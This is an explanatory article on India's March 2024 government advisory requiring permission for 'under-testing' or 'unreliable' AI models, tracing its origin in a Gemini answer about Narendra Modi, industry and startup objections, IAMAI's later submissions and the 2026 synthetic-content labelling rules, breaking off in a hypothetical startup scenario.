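# IAMAI, Indian industry and the government's March 2024 advisory on under-tested AI models

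## What led to the 1 March 2024 advisory and what it required

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) told internet companies to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or "unreliable" artificial intelligence models to users in India. It did so in an advisory, a letter setting out what it expects of companies. Startup founders, investors and lawyers objected within days, and ministers narrowed the advisory's scope in public statements. On 15 March, MeitY replaced the advisory with a second one. According to IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI*, the new text dropped the permission requirement and a demand for status reports from the companies.

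### The ministry, the industry body and the law

MeitY writes India's rules for online services. Ashwini Vaishnaw headed the ministry at the time, and Rajeev Chandrasekhar was its minister of state, a more junior post.

Many of the companies that MeitY regulates belong to the Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), a not-for-profit industry body founded in 2004. IAMAI (2023) reported over 500 member companies, and IAMAI (2024) reported over 600. The members range from startups to multinationals, and IAMAI's website lists Google, whose chatbot set off the dispute, as one of them. By its own description, IAMAI works on public policy, runs conferences, publishes research, and promotes startups and consumer trust. It took part in the government's consultation on the rules that the March 1 advisory later invoked. Because its membership is so broad, IAMAI does not always speak for every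 member. In its 2024 submission to the telecom regulator, it noted that one member, the telecom operator Airtel, held different views.

The Information Technology Act, 2000 (IT Act) is the main Indian law on online services, and it is relevant here mainly because of one category, the intermediary. An intermediary is anyone who receives, stores or transmits electronic records for someone else, or provides a service concerning those records. *Analysis*, a legal commentary on both advisories (Tripathy, 2024), gives examples including telecom operators, search engines, online marketplaces and cyber cafes.

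Section 79 of the Act gives intermediaries safe harbour. If a user posts something defamatory, the user is liable and the company that hosts the post is not, provided the company meets certain conditions. PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* dates this exemption to a 2008 amendment. The exemption covers only "third party information", according to the text of the section reproduced by UNODC (2000), the United Nations crime office. IAMAI argued in 2024 that safe harbour covers services that mask phone numbers, stressing that such an intermediary neither starts the transmission nor selects or changes its contents.

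A chatbot fits this scheme badly because it composes its answers, whereas a search engine points to pages that other people wrote. The Act does not make clear whose information a chatbot's answer is, and the IT Rules do not settle the question either. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, observed that the Rules do not expressly include AI models in the definition of an intermediary or a publisher.

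Safe harbour also depends on due diligence, a duty detailed in MeitY's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* (2021), known as the IT Rules. Rule 3(1)(b), the most relevant provision here, requires an intermediary to tell its users what content they may not post and to make reasonable efforts to keep them from posting it. Vikaspedia's *MeitY issues advisory to all intermediaries to comply with existing IT rules* (2023), a reprint of a government press release, lists eleven kinds of prohibited content. The prohibited material includes, according to the rule's text on the legal database Indian Kanoon, content that harms children, infringes copyright, impersonates another person, threatens the security of India or spreads misinformation. An intermediary that neglects this duty risks losing its safe harbour and, with it, the defence that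 someone else posted the unlawful content.

### The Gemini answer

In February 2024 an X user posted screenshots of an exchange in which Gemini, Google's chatbot, was asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi is a fascist. According to the Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws* (2024), Gemini answered that Modi had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist", citing the Hindu nationalism of his party (the BJP), a crackdown on dissent and violence against religious minorities. Gemini had reportedly given no clear answer to similar questions about other leaders, including Donald Trump, and the contrast fed accusations of bias.

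Chandrasekhar responded on X on 23 February, writing that the answer directly violated Rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules and several provisions of the criminal code. He tagged Google's accounts and his own ministry.

The rule fits Gemini's answer awkwardly. Its misinformation clause covers content that "knowingly and intentionally" communicates a falsehood, which describes a human user better than a chatbot. The clause also covers claims about government business that an official fact-check unit has identified as false, but according to Tripathy, the government did not designate such a unit until 20 March. Gemini had also attributed the description of Modi's policies to unnamed experts. The answer may still have been a violation, since the list in Rule 3(1)(b) is long and the minister also invoked the criminal code, but supporting that charge required more argument than would fit in a post on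 X.

Google replied the next day, according to The Pioneer's *Gemini not always reliable in responding to prompts* (2024). A spokesperson said the company had "worked quickly to address this issue" and that Gemini "may not always be reliable", especially on current events, political topics and evolving news. Chandrasekhar did not accept that as an excuse. "Safety and trust is a platform's legal obligation," he told the company, as The Tribune reported. A few weeks later Google restricted the kinds of election questions users could ask Gemini, in India and elsewhere.

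The March 1 advisory, issued one week after the minister's post, used the word "unreliable" as a ground for requiring permission. The word is close to Google's phrase, and Chandrasekhar's retelling brought the two closer. He told the Times of India that Google had apologised in reply to a government notice and admitted that the platform was unreliable. Free Press Journal's *Google Apologizes For AI Misstep, Admits Gemini's Unreliability On PM Modi Query* (2024) relayed the interview on 4 March, and Lokmat Times' *Google Apologizes to Indian Govt for Gemini's Unreliable Results on PM Modi* (2024) carried the same account, also based on the minister's word. Google's public statement was milder. It conceded errors on some kinds of prompt but did not call the product as a whole unreliable.

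The advisory mentions neither Google nor Gemini, but its timing and wording make it reasonable to infer that the ministry borrowed the word from Google's statement. *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), by the law firm JSA, also linked the advisory to the ministry's reaction to Gemini. If the ministry did borrow the word, it turned a company's disclaimer into a very wide regulatory category, because even the most widely used AI tools have error margins, as Tripathy pointed out.

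### The election and the earlier advisories

India was about to hold a general election, with almost a billion eligible voters and seven phases of voting from 19 April to 1 June. Officials had worried for months about deepfakes, which are realistic but fabricated video, audio or images of real people. Modi spoke publicly about the danger in November 2023. That month, according to *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (Sinha, 2024), the government advised "significant social media intermediaries" to take down a deepfake within 24 hours of a complaint from the person affected. The IT Rules use that term for social media services with at least five million registered users in India.

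Vaishnaw also announced plans that November for regulations specifically on deepfakes. No draft had appeared when MeitY issued another advisory on 26 December 2023, this time to all intermediaries. It directed them to comply with the existing IT Rules, especially Rule 3(1)(b), and to tell users clearly what content the rules prohibit. In a 2 February reply to the upper house of Parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2024), the government described a "zero tolerance policy" under which platforms had to caution users about prohibited content at login and at regular intervals afterwards.

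Some accounts, including JSA's, date the December advisory to the 23rd, but the March 1 advisory and the government's reply in Parliament both give the 26th.

All of this stayed within the existing rules on content, and the government's stated position was not to regulate AI models themselves. Deccan Herald's *Govt not considering to regulate AI growth* reports that on 5 April 2023 Vaishnaw told the Lok Sabha, the lower house, in writing that the government was "not considering bringing a law" on AI and had no plan to regulate its growth. He acknowledged ethical concerns and risks, and pointed to official work on standards for responsible AI. According to Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI*, he was answering a question from the MP Shyam Singh Yadav, a few days after Sridhar Vembu, the head of the software company Zoho, had urged the government to regulate AI at once.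 No new law had been passed when MeitY asked companies to seek permission eleven months later.

### The advisory, clause by clause

MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), the March 1 advisory, is a two-page letter signed by Sandip Chatterjee, the coordinator of the ministry's cyber law group. It opens as a continuation of the December advisory, and the ministry enclosed copies of that advisory and the IT Rules. Chatterjee wrote that intermediaries and platforms were failing in their due diligence, but he gave no examples before listing the ministry's instructions.

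The advisory required companies to ensure that AI models, software or algorithms on their services did not permit users to post or share anything unlawful under Rule 3(1)(b), or to break any other provision of the IT Act. Most of this restates existing law, except that the rule requires reasonable efforts, while the advisory required companies to ensure the result. That difference is large for a company whose model can produce text on any subject in answer to any prompt.

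**Bias and elections.** The advisory also required companies to ensure that nothing on their systems, whether AI or not, allowed "any bias or discrimination" or threatened the integrity of elections. The ministry did not set a threshold or name a test for compliance. In Tripathy's reading, Rule 3(1)(b) already covered election misinformation, so the election requirement added little. The bias requirement was harder to comply with. Tripathy noted that many Indian languages attach a gender to nouns, so a model can give a gendered answer where the user expected a neutral one, and some biases appear only when people use a system in a particular setting.

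BTG Advaya's *India's IT Ministry Issues 'Advisory' On AI Products* (2024) identifies paragraph 2(c) as the disputed clause. It covers "under-testing / unreliable" AI models, generative AI, software and algorithms. Making them available to users on the "Indian Internet" "must be done so with explicit permission of the Government of India". Before deployment, a company also had to label the product with the "possible and inherent fallibility or unreliability" of its output. The advisory said that a "consent popup" "may" be used to give users the same warning, so the popup was optional.

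Read literally, the clause covers far more than chatbots, since "software(s) or algorithm(s)" could describe a spam filter or a recommendation feed. Its limits therefore depend on the words "under-testing" and "unreliable", which, as Sinha pointed out, no Indian law defined. The IT Act and the IT Rules also do not define "platform", which MeitY used alongside "intermediary" throughout the letter. The clause does not specify which office to apply to, what evidence to submit or how long the government would take to decide.

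The advisory required companies to tell all users, including through their terms of service, that if they dealt in unlawful information, the content could be removed, and they could lose their accounts and be punished under the law. This was its least novel instruction and close to what the ministry had asked for in December.

The advisory's next paragraph covers services that let people create or alter text, audio or video in a way that could serve as misinformation or a deepfake. MeitY advised these services to label the material or embed a "permanent unique metadata or identifier" in it. An ambiguous "or" in the text leaves the identifier's purpose unclear. It could mean that the identifier need only show that a given company's tools made the content, or that it must also make it possible to identify the tool's user and the "creator or first originator" of the misinformation.

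The second reading would turn a label into a means of tracing people. India's IT Rules already required messaging services to make it possible to identify a message's first originator, a duty that PRS Legislative Research had criticised for its possible effect on privacy. The condition for labelling was also broad. Almost any realistic image or fluent paragraph could "potentially" mislead someone, so a cautious company would have had to mark nearly everything its tools produced.

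MeitY then "reiterated" that non-compliance with the IT Act and the Rules could have penal consequences for companies and for users whom the authorities identify, including prosecution under the Act and other criminal statutes. This sentence contains no penalty for ignoring the advisory itself, and therefore none for launching a model without permission unless the launch also broke an existing provision. A company's lawyer would have noticed this, but a founder reading the letter quickly might well have missed it.

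The ministry also requested compliance "with immediate effect" and an "Action Taken-cum-Status Report" within 15 days, which made the deadline 16 March. It replaced the advisory on 15 March, one day before the report was due.

The 1 March letter is addressed to all intermediaries and platforms, but it is less clear who received it. Inc42's *IT Ministry removes approval need for new AI models rollout* named eight recipients of the revised 15 March advisory, all large services such as Facebook, WhatsApp, Google and Microsoft. The Indian AI developers Sarvam AI and Krutrim did not receive the revised advisory. It is not known whether the 1 March letter went to the same eight companies.

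MeitY did not publish the 1 March advisory at first. On 12 March, two lawyers at Khaitan & Co. observed that it was still missing from the ministry's website, according to DataGuidance's *India* (2024). The ministry had handled the December advisory similarly, declining to share the full text, according to JURIST's *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes on social media platforms* (2023). A startup outside the ministry's mailing list therefore had to learn about the March advisory from the press, even though its wording covered startups that ran any kind of platform.

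The press quickly obtained most of the advisory's text. An agency report carried by NDTV quoted nearly every clause and led with the permission requirement. *Government advises platforms to comply with IT rules* (Singal, 2024) appeared on the Business Today website before ten on the Friday evening the advisory was released. It opened with the reminder about the IT Rules and mentioned the permission requirement only in its last paragraph.

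## The government's case for the advisory

The government argued that companies could already lose safe harbour and face liability under the criminal law. On this view, the March 1 advisory told them how to avoid these consequences and created no new offence.

### Unfinished products on a public network

Chandrasekhar, the minister of state, made most of the government's argument, much of it on X. In a post that Sinha quotes, he objected to companies that release "lab level /undertested AI platforms onto public Internet" and so cause harm or enable unlawful content. He compared this to testing a car on a public road.

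The comparison works well as an argument about liability. Pedestrians have not agreed to take part in the test, and calling the car a prototype does not protect them. A chatbot can also harm people who never use it, for instance by falsely accusing a named person of a crime. If a company gains users and publicity from an early release, it seems right that it should also be liable for the damage.

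The comparison with road-testing a car is weaker as an argument for requiring permission. An official can check a car's brakes before licensing a road test, because everyone knows what a car should do. Rahul Matthan, a technology lawyer at Trilegal, told NDTV Profit that nobody can fully test a general-purpose model, since its makers do not confine it to a narrow set of tasks. He agreed with the government that companies should test their models rigorously before release, and said it could perhaps insist on this. But some faults would remain, he said, and companies would have to correct them quickly. He gave the example of Google, which paused Gemini's image generation after users complained about the results.

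Chandrasekhar also argued that the advisory protected companies. In a 4 March post carried by Lokmat Times' *Advisory on need for permission for AI deployment not applicable to startups* (2024), he wrote that seeking permission, labelling a product and asking for users' consent "is an insurance policy to platforms who can otherwise be sued by consumers".

Labels and consent could plausibly give companies some protection from lawsuits. A user who has clicked through a warning about wrong answers will struggle to claim that the company misled them. The warning does not protect the company against anyone else, though, and in the Gemini affair the aggrieved party was the subject of the answer, not the user who asked for it. It is more doubtful that permission would protect a company. The letter contains no promise that a company with permission will keep its safe harbour or escape lawsuits, and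 Sinha found it unclear what legal provision would let the government offer such protection. Permission might have earned a company some useful goodwill at the ministry, but a consumer could still have sued it.

### What ministers told the public

In the first days after the advisory was issued, Chandrasekhar presented it as a preview of future law. He said it was "signalling that this is the future of regulation" and that the government was "doing it as an advisory today", according to TechCrunch's *India reverses AI stance, requires government approval for model launches*. The ministry acknowledged that the advisory was not legally binding. These statements are consistent if the government meant that companies should comply now because a binding version would follow. But the letter mentions no future law and does not describe compliance as voluntary.

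On Monday 4 March, after founders and investors had protested, Chandrasekhar wrote that the advisory "needs to be understood". He said it was aimed at "the Significant platforms" and that the permission requirement was "only for large platforms and will not apply to startups".

In a more irritable second post the same day, he complained of "noise and confusion" from people who ought to know better and added a shrugging emoji. He said that labelling and explicit consent were the best protection, and that a major platform should also "take permission from govt before u deploy error prone platforms", as quoted by CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site.

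The two posts differ slightly. The first can be read as limiting the whole advisory to significant platforms. In the second, the advice on labelling and consent applies to everyone and only permission depends on size, so a startup would still have had work to do.

Neither version appears in the letter, which is addressed to all intermediaries and platforms and has no exemption for small ones. It also does not define a "significant platform". Sinha assumed that the minister meant a significant social media intermediary, the IT Rules' category for large social media services. The Rules reserve the term "social media intermediary" for services that mainly connect users with one another, which a chatbot does not do. On Sinha's reading, Google would qualify through YouTube, but a company that offered only a chatbot might fall outside the advisory however many people used it. JSA noted that "startup"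 is also unclear. A young company with ten million users could claim to be a startup while also being a large platform.

The exemption is also hard to reconcile with the insurance argument. If permission protects a company from lawsuits, Sinha asked, why deny that protection to startups? The government could reply that a large service reaches more voters and can handle the paperwork more easily. That is a sensible reason for treating companies differently, but it implies that permission is a burden the ministry spared small firms, not the insurance Chandrasekhar had described. The exemption would not have fully shielded startups from the requirement's effects either, because many of them build on large companies' models. Matthan expected that the more cautious large companies might withdraw models from India while they waited for permission.

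Vaishnaw, the senior minister, described the advisory as a measure for AI on social media, and not for AI in fields such as agriculture or healthcare. According to JSA, he and Chandrasekhar also confirmed that the advisory was not binding and only encouraged companies to comply voluntarily, so that they could avoid legal action by consumers. But the letter is not limited to any sector, and its request for status reports is hard to reconcile with voluntary compliance.

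### How much a post on X is worth

A company could reasonably have ignored the permission requirement if it relied on the ministers' statements, but not if it relied on the letter. Matthan had no doubt that companies should follow the letter. He told NDTV Profit that lawyers had once advised clients only on laws and regulations and now advised on advisories too, but he would not extend that to posts on X. He pointed out that X is itself an intermediary, and that nobody could know how long it would be allowed to keep the post or whether the post would count as evidence of what the government intended. He wanted the ministry to write the exemption into the advisory.

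IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also questioned whether comments on a minister's personal account had legal standing. It noted that the comments differed from the letter, which left companies less sure whom the advisory covered.

The posts still indicated how the ministry intended to act. A small developer could infer that MeitY was unlikely to pursue it for launching a model without permission, since doing so after such a public assurance would have embarrassed the ministry. But the minister could not speak for a court or a private litigant. In the second post he warned of existing criminal and technology laws, and a minister cannot exempt startups from those laws by posting on X.

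### Whose words are a chatbot's answer?

The government assumed that existing law already covered products like Gemini. According to CoinGeek's summary, Chandrasekhar warned in his second post of legal consequences for platforms that enable unlawful content and for those that directly produce it. The assumption is reasonable for criminal law, because publishing through software is no general defence. It is harder to support under Rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules, which requires an intermediary to make reasonable efforts about what its users post.

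The rule clearly covers some uses of AI. If someone fakes a video of a candidate and uploads it to Instagram, Instagram is an intermediary and the video is user content, whatever software made it. Gemini is different because the user typed a question and Google's model generated the reply.

If the reply counts as the user's content because the user's prompt produced it, Google is an intermediary and the rule applies. But safe harbour applies too, and Google breaks the rule only if it failed to make reasonable efforts, which one bad answer would not prove. If the reply is Google's own, Google has no safe harbour for it and must answer for it much as a newspaper does for its articles. This fits the government's broader claim that companies are responsible for their products, but it also takes the reply outside a rule about users' posts, so a letter about intermediaries' due diligence is the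 wrong instrument. The ministry may have hoped to avoid this problem by addressing "platforms" as well, but an undefined word cannot extend a rule that applies to intermediaries.

The ministry seems to have known of the gap. According to the law firm AZB & Partners (2024), MeitY had indicated that it might amend Rule 3(1)(b) to make due diligence for AI models a condition of safe harbour, in case a planned Digital India Act took longer than expected. This amendment would have been largely unnecessary if the rule had already plainly covered AI models, although an amendment can merely clarify a rule.

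Section 79 of the IT Act protects an intermediary that does not initiate a transmission, select its recipient or modify the data. MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), drafted by a committee, say it "appears" that this immunity would not be available to many AI systems that generate or modify content. They recommend amending the Act to clarify how the law classifies AI systems, what their obligations are and who is liable.

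In July 2026 the government was asked in the Lok Sabha whether generative AI systems, including chatbots, are intermediaries, and whether it planned guidelines to separate systems that only give access to other people's content from those that generate their own. Jitin Prasada, by then a minister of state at MeitY, replied in writing on 29 July that the IT Act is technology-neutral. He said that whether an AI service is an intermediary and qualifies for safe harbour "depends upon the nature of the service provided", its functions and the applicable law, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026).

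The reply gives a defensible account of the law, since one product can show a user a list of links and then write an essay, and it makes sense to treat the two functions differently. But it falls short as an answer, because the question had already distinguished between the functions and asked on which side chatbots fall. The reply also undercuts the confidence with which Chandrasekhar had called Gemini's answer a direct violation of Rule 3(1)(b) in February 2024. If a chatbot's status depends on what it does, someone has to examine what Gemini does before deciding that the rule applies to it.

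In the reply, Prasada also cited amended IT Rules, in force since 20 February 2026. These require intermediaries to use technical measures to stop users from creating or sharing unlawful "synthetically generated information", meaning computer-made or computer-altered content that appears real. A company can prevent the creation of a fake only if it controls the tool, so the amendments seem to treat some providers of generative tools as intermediaries and the user as the creator. The amendments may still not cover the kind of answer that started the dispute, because Gemini's answer about Modi was text and the new definitions centre on audio and visual material, as The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) describes them.

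Indian courts have begun to hear related cases. The Calcutta High Court refused interim relief to IndiaMART, an online marketplace, in its suit against OpenAI, ruling that ChatGPT's omission of IndiaMART links was not a trademark injury. Commenting on the ruling in *Generative AI*, Mohapatra (2026) asks whether a system like ChatGPT is an intermediary or an "originator", the IT Act's term for someone who generates or sends a message. The Act's definition of an originator excludes intermediaries, so a company cannot be both for the same message.

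### Prior approval since 2024

By November 2025 Chandrasekhar's forecast about regulation looked wrong. The committee behind MeitY's guidelines concluded that India did not need a separate AI law, given its current assessment of the risks. It preferred to govern the uses of AI through each sector's regulators rather than regulate the underlying technology. Its summary of recommendations relies largely on voluntary measures, some of which could become mandatory as the industry matures, and contains nothing like the advisory's permission requirement. Balaraman Ravindran, the committee's chair, said the document was "not AI regulation or anything like that", because the committee did not want people to think it would throttle adoption, according to The Hindu's *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025).

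One recommendation does resemble Chandrasekhar's insurance policy. The committee proposed regulatory sandboxes, where developers could test new technology under controlled conditions with "reasonable legal immunities" if they published what they tested, the safeguards they used and the risks they observed. Companies would know what they were getting in return for supervision, which was never explained in the 2024 letter.

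The government soon put more weight on control. In December 2025, Prasada told the upper house that the guidelines did not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems (Lokmat Times, *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI*, 2025). The guidelines are voluntary and cannot forbid a launch, so any such restriction would have to come from existing law or a sector's regulator.

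During 2026 ministers and officials moved towards new legislation. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, had indicated when the guidelines came out that there were no immediate plans for an AI law. In July he said "it appears that the time is getting right", according to Kumar's *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (2026). On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper, but insisted that a law alone could not regulate AI and that India needed a "techno-legal approach", which combines legal rules with technical tools such as watermarks. On 23 October he said that AI's risks now warranted a law and additional regulation, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

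That paper may bring back some form of check before release. The Gujarati outlet Akila News (2026), citing other reports, wrote on 16 November that the government was considering mandatory safety tests before companies could offer advanced models to the public. The advisory of 1 March 2024 singled out models for being unreliable, whereas the reported proposal concerns models that are dangerous because they are powerful. A required test could give companies a standard to meet, which the permission requirement did not, although much would depend on who ran the test and whether an official could still refuse a model that had passed.

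Vaishnaw had promised the consultation paper within 30 days. It was still not out on 6 December, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

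## The objections of IAMAI, startups and investors

The March 1 advisory affected both the large platforms and the startups among IAMAI's members, so IAMAI was an obvious body to respond. No public statement from IAMAI on the advisory is known. It may have written to MeitY or met officials privately, as trade bodies often do, but there is no public record of either.

IAMAI was also in a dispute with Google that week. *IAMAI urges Google to halt delisting of Indian apps amid policy dispute* (Dixit, 2024) reports that on 1 March IAMAI publicly urged Google not to remove Indian companies' apps from its Play Store. Google had said earlier that day that Indian developers had had more than three years to adapt to its policies. It removed more than a dozen apps, including the matchmaking service Shaadi.com. Eastern Mirror's *Majority of apps yet to be relisted on Google Play* (2024) reports that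 on 3 March IAMAI said most of the apps were still missing and called Google's measures "unfair and disproportionate".

The association may have been silent because the Play Store dispute took up its attention. The advisory also divided its members after Chandrasekhar said on 4 March that only large platforms needed permission, and that division could explain the silence too. Both explanations are guesses.

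Nasscom, the trade association of India's technology industry, also seems to have stayed out of the argument. Its March bulletin (Nasscom, 2024) describes a closed-door workshop on synthetic media that Nasscom held for the government on 27 February, three days before the advisory, but does not mention the advisory itself. MeitY officials attended the workshop, and experts presented ways to detect malicious fakes and trace where content came from. A month later Nasscom (2024) summarised the revised advisory without comment and listed no submission of its own about it. Nasscom's president, Debjani Ghosh, had warned that too much emphasis on regulation could hold back Indian AI, but CIOTechOutlook's *Overemphasis on Regulation Could Impede India's AI Growth* (2024) reported her remarks on 17 February, before the advisory was issued.

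### What IAMAI argued in 2025

IAMAI did take public positions on AI regulation later. In August 2025 it wrote to MeitY about the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023, India's privacy law. The Act does not cover personal data that people have made public themselves or that someone has published under a legal duty. According to *IAMAI raises concerns over DPDP Act clause impacting AI model training* (Nagar, 2025), IAMAI argued that an AI company cannot practically work out whether each person in a large dataset published their own data. Data published under a legal duty is also hard to identify, because other people copy and repost it.

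IAMAI asked the government to amend the DPDP Act so that companies could train and fine-tune models on publicly available personal data. According to Inc42's *IAMAI Flags Concerns Over DPDP Act Clause Impacting AI Model Training*, it proposed as a stopgap that the government use section 17(5), which lets it exempt companies from parts of the Act during the first five years. The association said that the restrictions would hurt startups and small developers most, and that the United States and China had kept such burdens on AI companies light.

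IAMAI recorded at the start of the submission that two members, the telecom operator Reliance Jio and the broadcaster Culver Max Entertainment, disagreed with it. The submission described a real practical difficulty, but the exemption would also have freed companies from the Act's duties towards the people whose data they used for training.

IAMAI's second submission concerned a measure that first appeared in the March 1 advisory. On 22 October 2025, MeitY published draft amendments to the IT Rules on synthetically generated information. The draft required services that let people make such content to label it or embed a "permanent unique metadata or identifier", the same phrase MeitY had used in the advisory. The label had to cover at least 10% of the content, according to Nishith Desai Associates' *Proposed rules for AI generated content amid deepfake concerns* (2025). The draft also required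 large social media services to ask users whether their uploads were synthetic and to check the answers with technical tools.

IAMAI responded on 13 November, the last day of an extended consultation. It called the draft "unimplementable" and predicted "large-scale disruptions" to India's digital economy. Aryan's *AI content norms unimplementable* reports that IAMAI argued the IT Act, the IT Rules and the criminal code already dealt with harmful synthetic content. It wanted the ministry to stay technology-neutral and act against unlawful content however it was made.

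IAMAI also called the draft's definition, which covered computer-generated material that appeared "reasonably authentic", "vague and highly subjective". It pointed out that colour-corrected photographs and cleaned-up audio recordings appear authentic but mislead nobody, and that obvious satire, which is deliberately inauthentic, is also harmless. It considered labelling "premature" because the technology was not yet reliable, did not work across services and did not protect privacy. In the Hindustan Times, Sharma (2025) reported a further objection that checking users' declarations on every post was neither technically feasible nor legally sound.

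The examples make a good case against the definition. The argument from existing law is weaker. Defamatory fake videos were already unlawful, but the existing rules did not require labels on lawful synthetic videos. Someone who thinks viewers should always know when a realistic video is synthetic would still want a new rule.

### What the final labelling rules kept

MeitY notified the final rules on 10 February 2026 and gave companies ten days to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. The ministry had narrowed the definition of synthetically generated information to exclude routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational or design work, as Rediff's *Govt tightens rules on AI-generated content, deepfakes* (2026) reported. That should exempt the colour-corrected photograph. The ministry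 also dropped the 10% minimum. The law firm Freshfields notes that labels now only have to be clear and prominent.

IAMAI's broader objections failed. Labelling remained mandatory, and large platforms must still collect and verify users' declarations, according to LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026). The ministry also cut the deadline from 36 hours to three for removing content under a government or court order, whether or not AI was involved. Other companies and groups had also commented on the draft, so the concessions cannot be credited to IAMAI alone.

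### Speed, cost and competition

In March 2024 the public objections came from individual founders and investors, lawyers and policy groups. Some of the best-known critics were in the United States. CoinGeek reported that Martin Casado, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called the permission requirement a "travesty" and "anti innovation". Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory "a bad move by India". Deccan Herald's *AI advisory not aimed at startups, says minister without clarifying term* (2024) reports that one X user called the advisory India's "AI Salt Tax", after the colonial tax that Gandhi defied in 1930.

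These posts contain more indignation than argument, but The Decoder's *India tightens regulation of AI models from major tech platforms* reported that some Indian startups and investors feared long approvals would make the country less competitive. The letter set no time limit for a decision, so a company that applied could not plan its launch. Foreign companies would also have needed permission to serve Indian users, but the delay would have hurt Indian developers more, since many launch at home first and need early customers to raise money.

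Startups also complained, Sinha recorded, that only giant corporations could afford the extra testing and the approval process. An application may be nearly as much work for a small company as for a large one, which already employs lawyers to do it. The startup exemption would have answered this complaint if founders had known who qualified. One of the calmer responses came from Pratik Desai, founder of the farming technology company Kissan AI, who called the exemption "a good start" and asked the government to define a startup by revenue and number of users.

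The Global Trade Research Initiative, a think tank, argued that because AI was so new, every company in the field could claim the exemption by calling itself a startup, according to Communications Today's *Govt’s AI advisory sparks expert discontent, urges clarity*. It also argued that a large platform could qualify by moving its AI business into a new company. A revenue threshold like Desai's would not prevent this by itself, because a new subsidiary has no revenue. The ministry would also have had to consider the parent company's size.

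A claim spread on X that every generative model would need approval, even small open-source ones. Chandrasekhar attributed such fears to a misunderstanding. The claim was exaggerated, since the clause covered only "under-testing / unreliable" models. But the letter made no exception for small or open-source models, so worries about those had a basis in the text.

### How a company tests a model without users

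Matthan points out that nobody can fully test a general-purpose model before release. Developers find many faults only when large numbers of people use a product in unexpected ways. If the government uses the permission requirement to hold back a model until it is reliable, developers won't get much of the evidence that would help them make it reliable.

The advisory's wording made this worse because it covered any "under-testing" model made available to users. That clearly includes a public beta, in which a company offers an unfinished product to volunteers and collects their complaints. A company would therefore have needed permission to run the test that might have shown it did not need permission.

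Companies should still test some models privately before releasing them to the public. They can learn a lot from their own staff, paid testers and a few hundred invited users, but a careless company may skip all of that. The ministry could have encouraged such staged releases by exempting small trials from the advisory, but it did not.

### "Under-testing" and "unreliable"

The vagueness of the two words drew more detailed criticism than anything else in the letter. Hasgeek's *AI ecosystem feedback on MeitY's Advisory* gives the fullest account of this criticism from the developers' side. Hasgeek, which hosts technology communities, gathered the views of developers, founders, lawyers and policy analysts in its Fifth Elephant community and listed nine concerns to send to MeitY. Several were about missing definitions and standards. Nobody had explained how to test a model for bias or for its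 effect on elections, or how to measure the "fallibility" that a company had to put on its label.

Contributors also did not know whether companies that had not received the letter had to send MeitY a status report, or whether the minister's posts on X had any legal force. They asked the ministry to extend the deadline, consult the public, issue official clarifications and reconsider the compliance clause until enforceable regulations existed.

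Tripathy, of the law firm PSA, similarly argued that a company had no way to show that its model was adequately tested, because India had no testing standard for AI models, certification, recognised laboratories or regulatory sandbox. Jameela Sahiba of The Dialogue, a policy group, made the same complaint about the approval process and its timelines. According to Mondaq's *Navigating MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models*, Chandrasekhar presented a possible demonstration or stress test for applicants as a way to make scrutiny more rigorous, but the letter mentions neither.

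The terms "under-testing" and "unreliable" also cause different problems. "Under-testing" describes a stage of development, so a company could easily escape the requirement by announcing that it had finished testing. "Unreliable" describes the product. Since every language model makes mistakes, no amount of testing would guarantee a model's exemption, and on this reading the requirement covered the whole industry.

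*India Warns Devs — No Unreliable AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, interpreted the advisory as covering models that "their developers consider unreliable or still in testing". Under this interpretation, the developer's own judgement determines whether a model needs permission. That would reward overconfidence, because a developer could avoid the requirement by denying a model's faults. Google's experience in February had already given companies a reason to be less candid. The labelling duty added to the problem, since a company that warned users of "inherent fallibility" had more or less conceded that its model was unreliable.

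### What investors wanted

On 5 March the law firm Ikigai Law hosted 20 people in Bengaluru, including founders, venture capitalists, company lawyers and policy advisers, to discuss the advisory. Everyone agreed that the advisory was a knee-jerk response, according to Ikigai Law's *A Roundtable On AI* (2024). The minister's clarification the day before had not reassured them. It left unclear whether unicorns (startups valued at more than a billion dollars) were exempt as startups or covered as large platforms.

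The investors said that "baseline certainty" from appropriate regulation gave them confidence to invest, but they preferred rules based on the risk and harm of particular uses. Some participants wanted certifications with specific checklists, which the advisory lacked. Founders were warier of detailed rules, citing the cost of employing a data protection officer under the privacy law, even for companies unlikely to harm anyone.

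Participants disagreed about a proposal for a self-regulatory body that would set safety parameters and share them with the government. Some thought it would bring few practical benefits or suffer from its members' competing interests. One speaker preferred an agency like IN-SPACe, which regulates and promotes India's private space industry. Most of the participants' suggestions for replacing the advisory would have given companies clearer guidance.

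### A hypothetical launch on 5 March 2024

An imaginary six-person company in Bengaluru has fine-tuned an open-source language model, meaning trained it further, on Kannada-language questions about farming. It plans to put the resulting chatbot on its website on 5 March 2024. It has tested the chatbot on 1,000 questions, and an agronomist judged 40 of the answers wrong.

The founders first have to find the advisory, which is not on the ministry's website. Under the advisory, they should put a warning on the chatbot before launch, for example in a popup, and tell users in the terms of service what may happen to people who deal in unlawful content. They must also keep the chatbot from producing such content, showing bias or threatening the integrity of elections, but the advisory includes no method of checking for bias or threats to elections.

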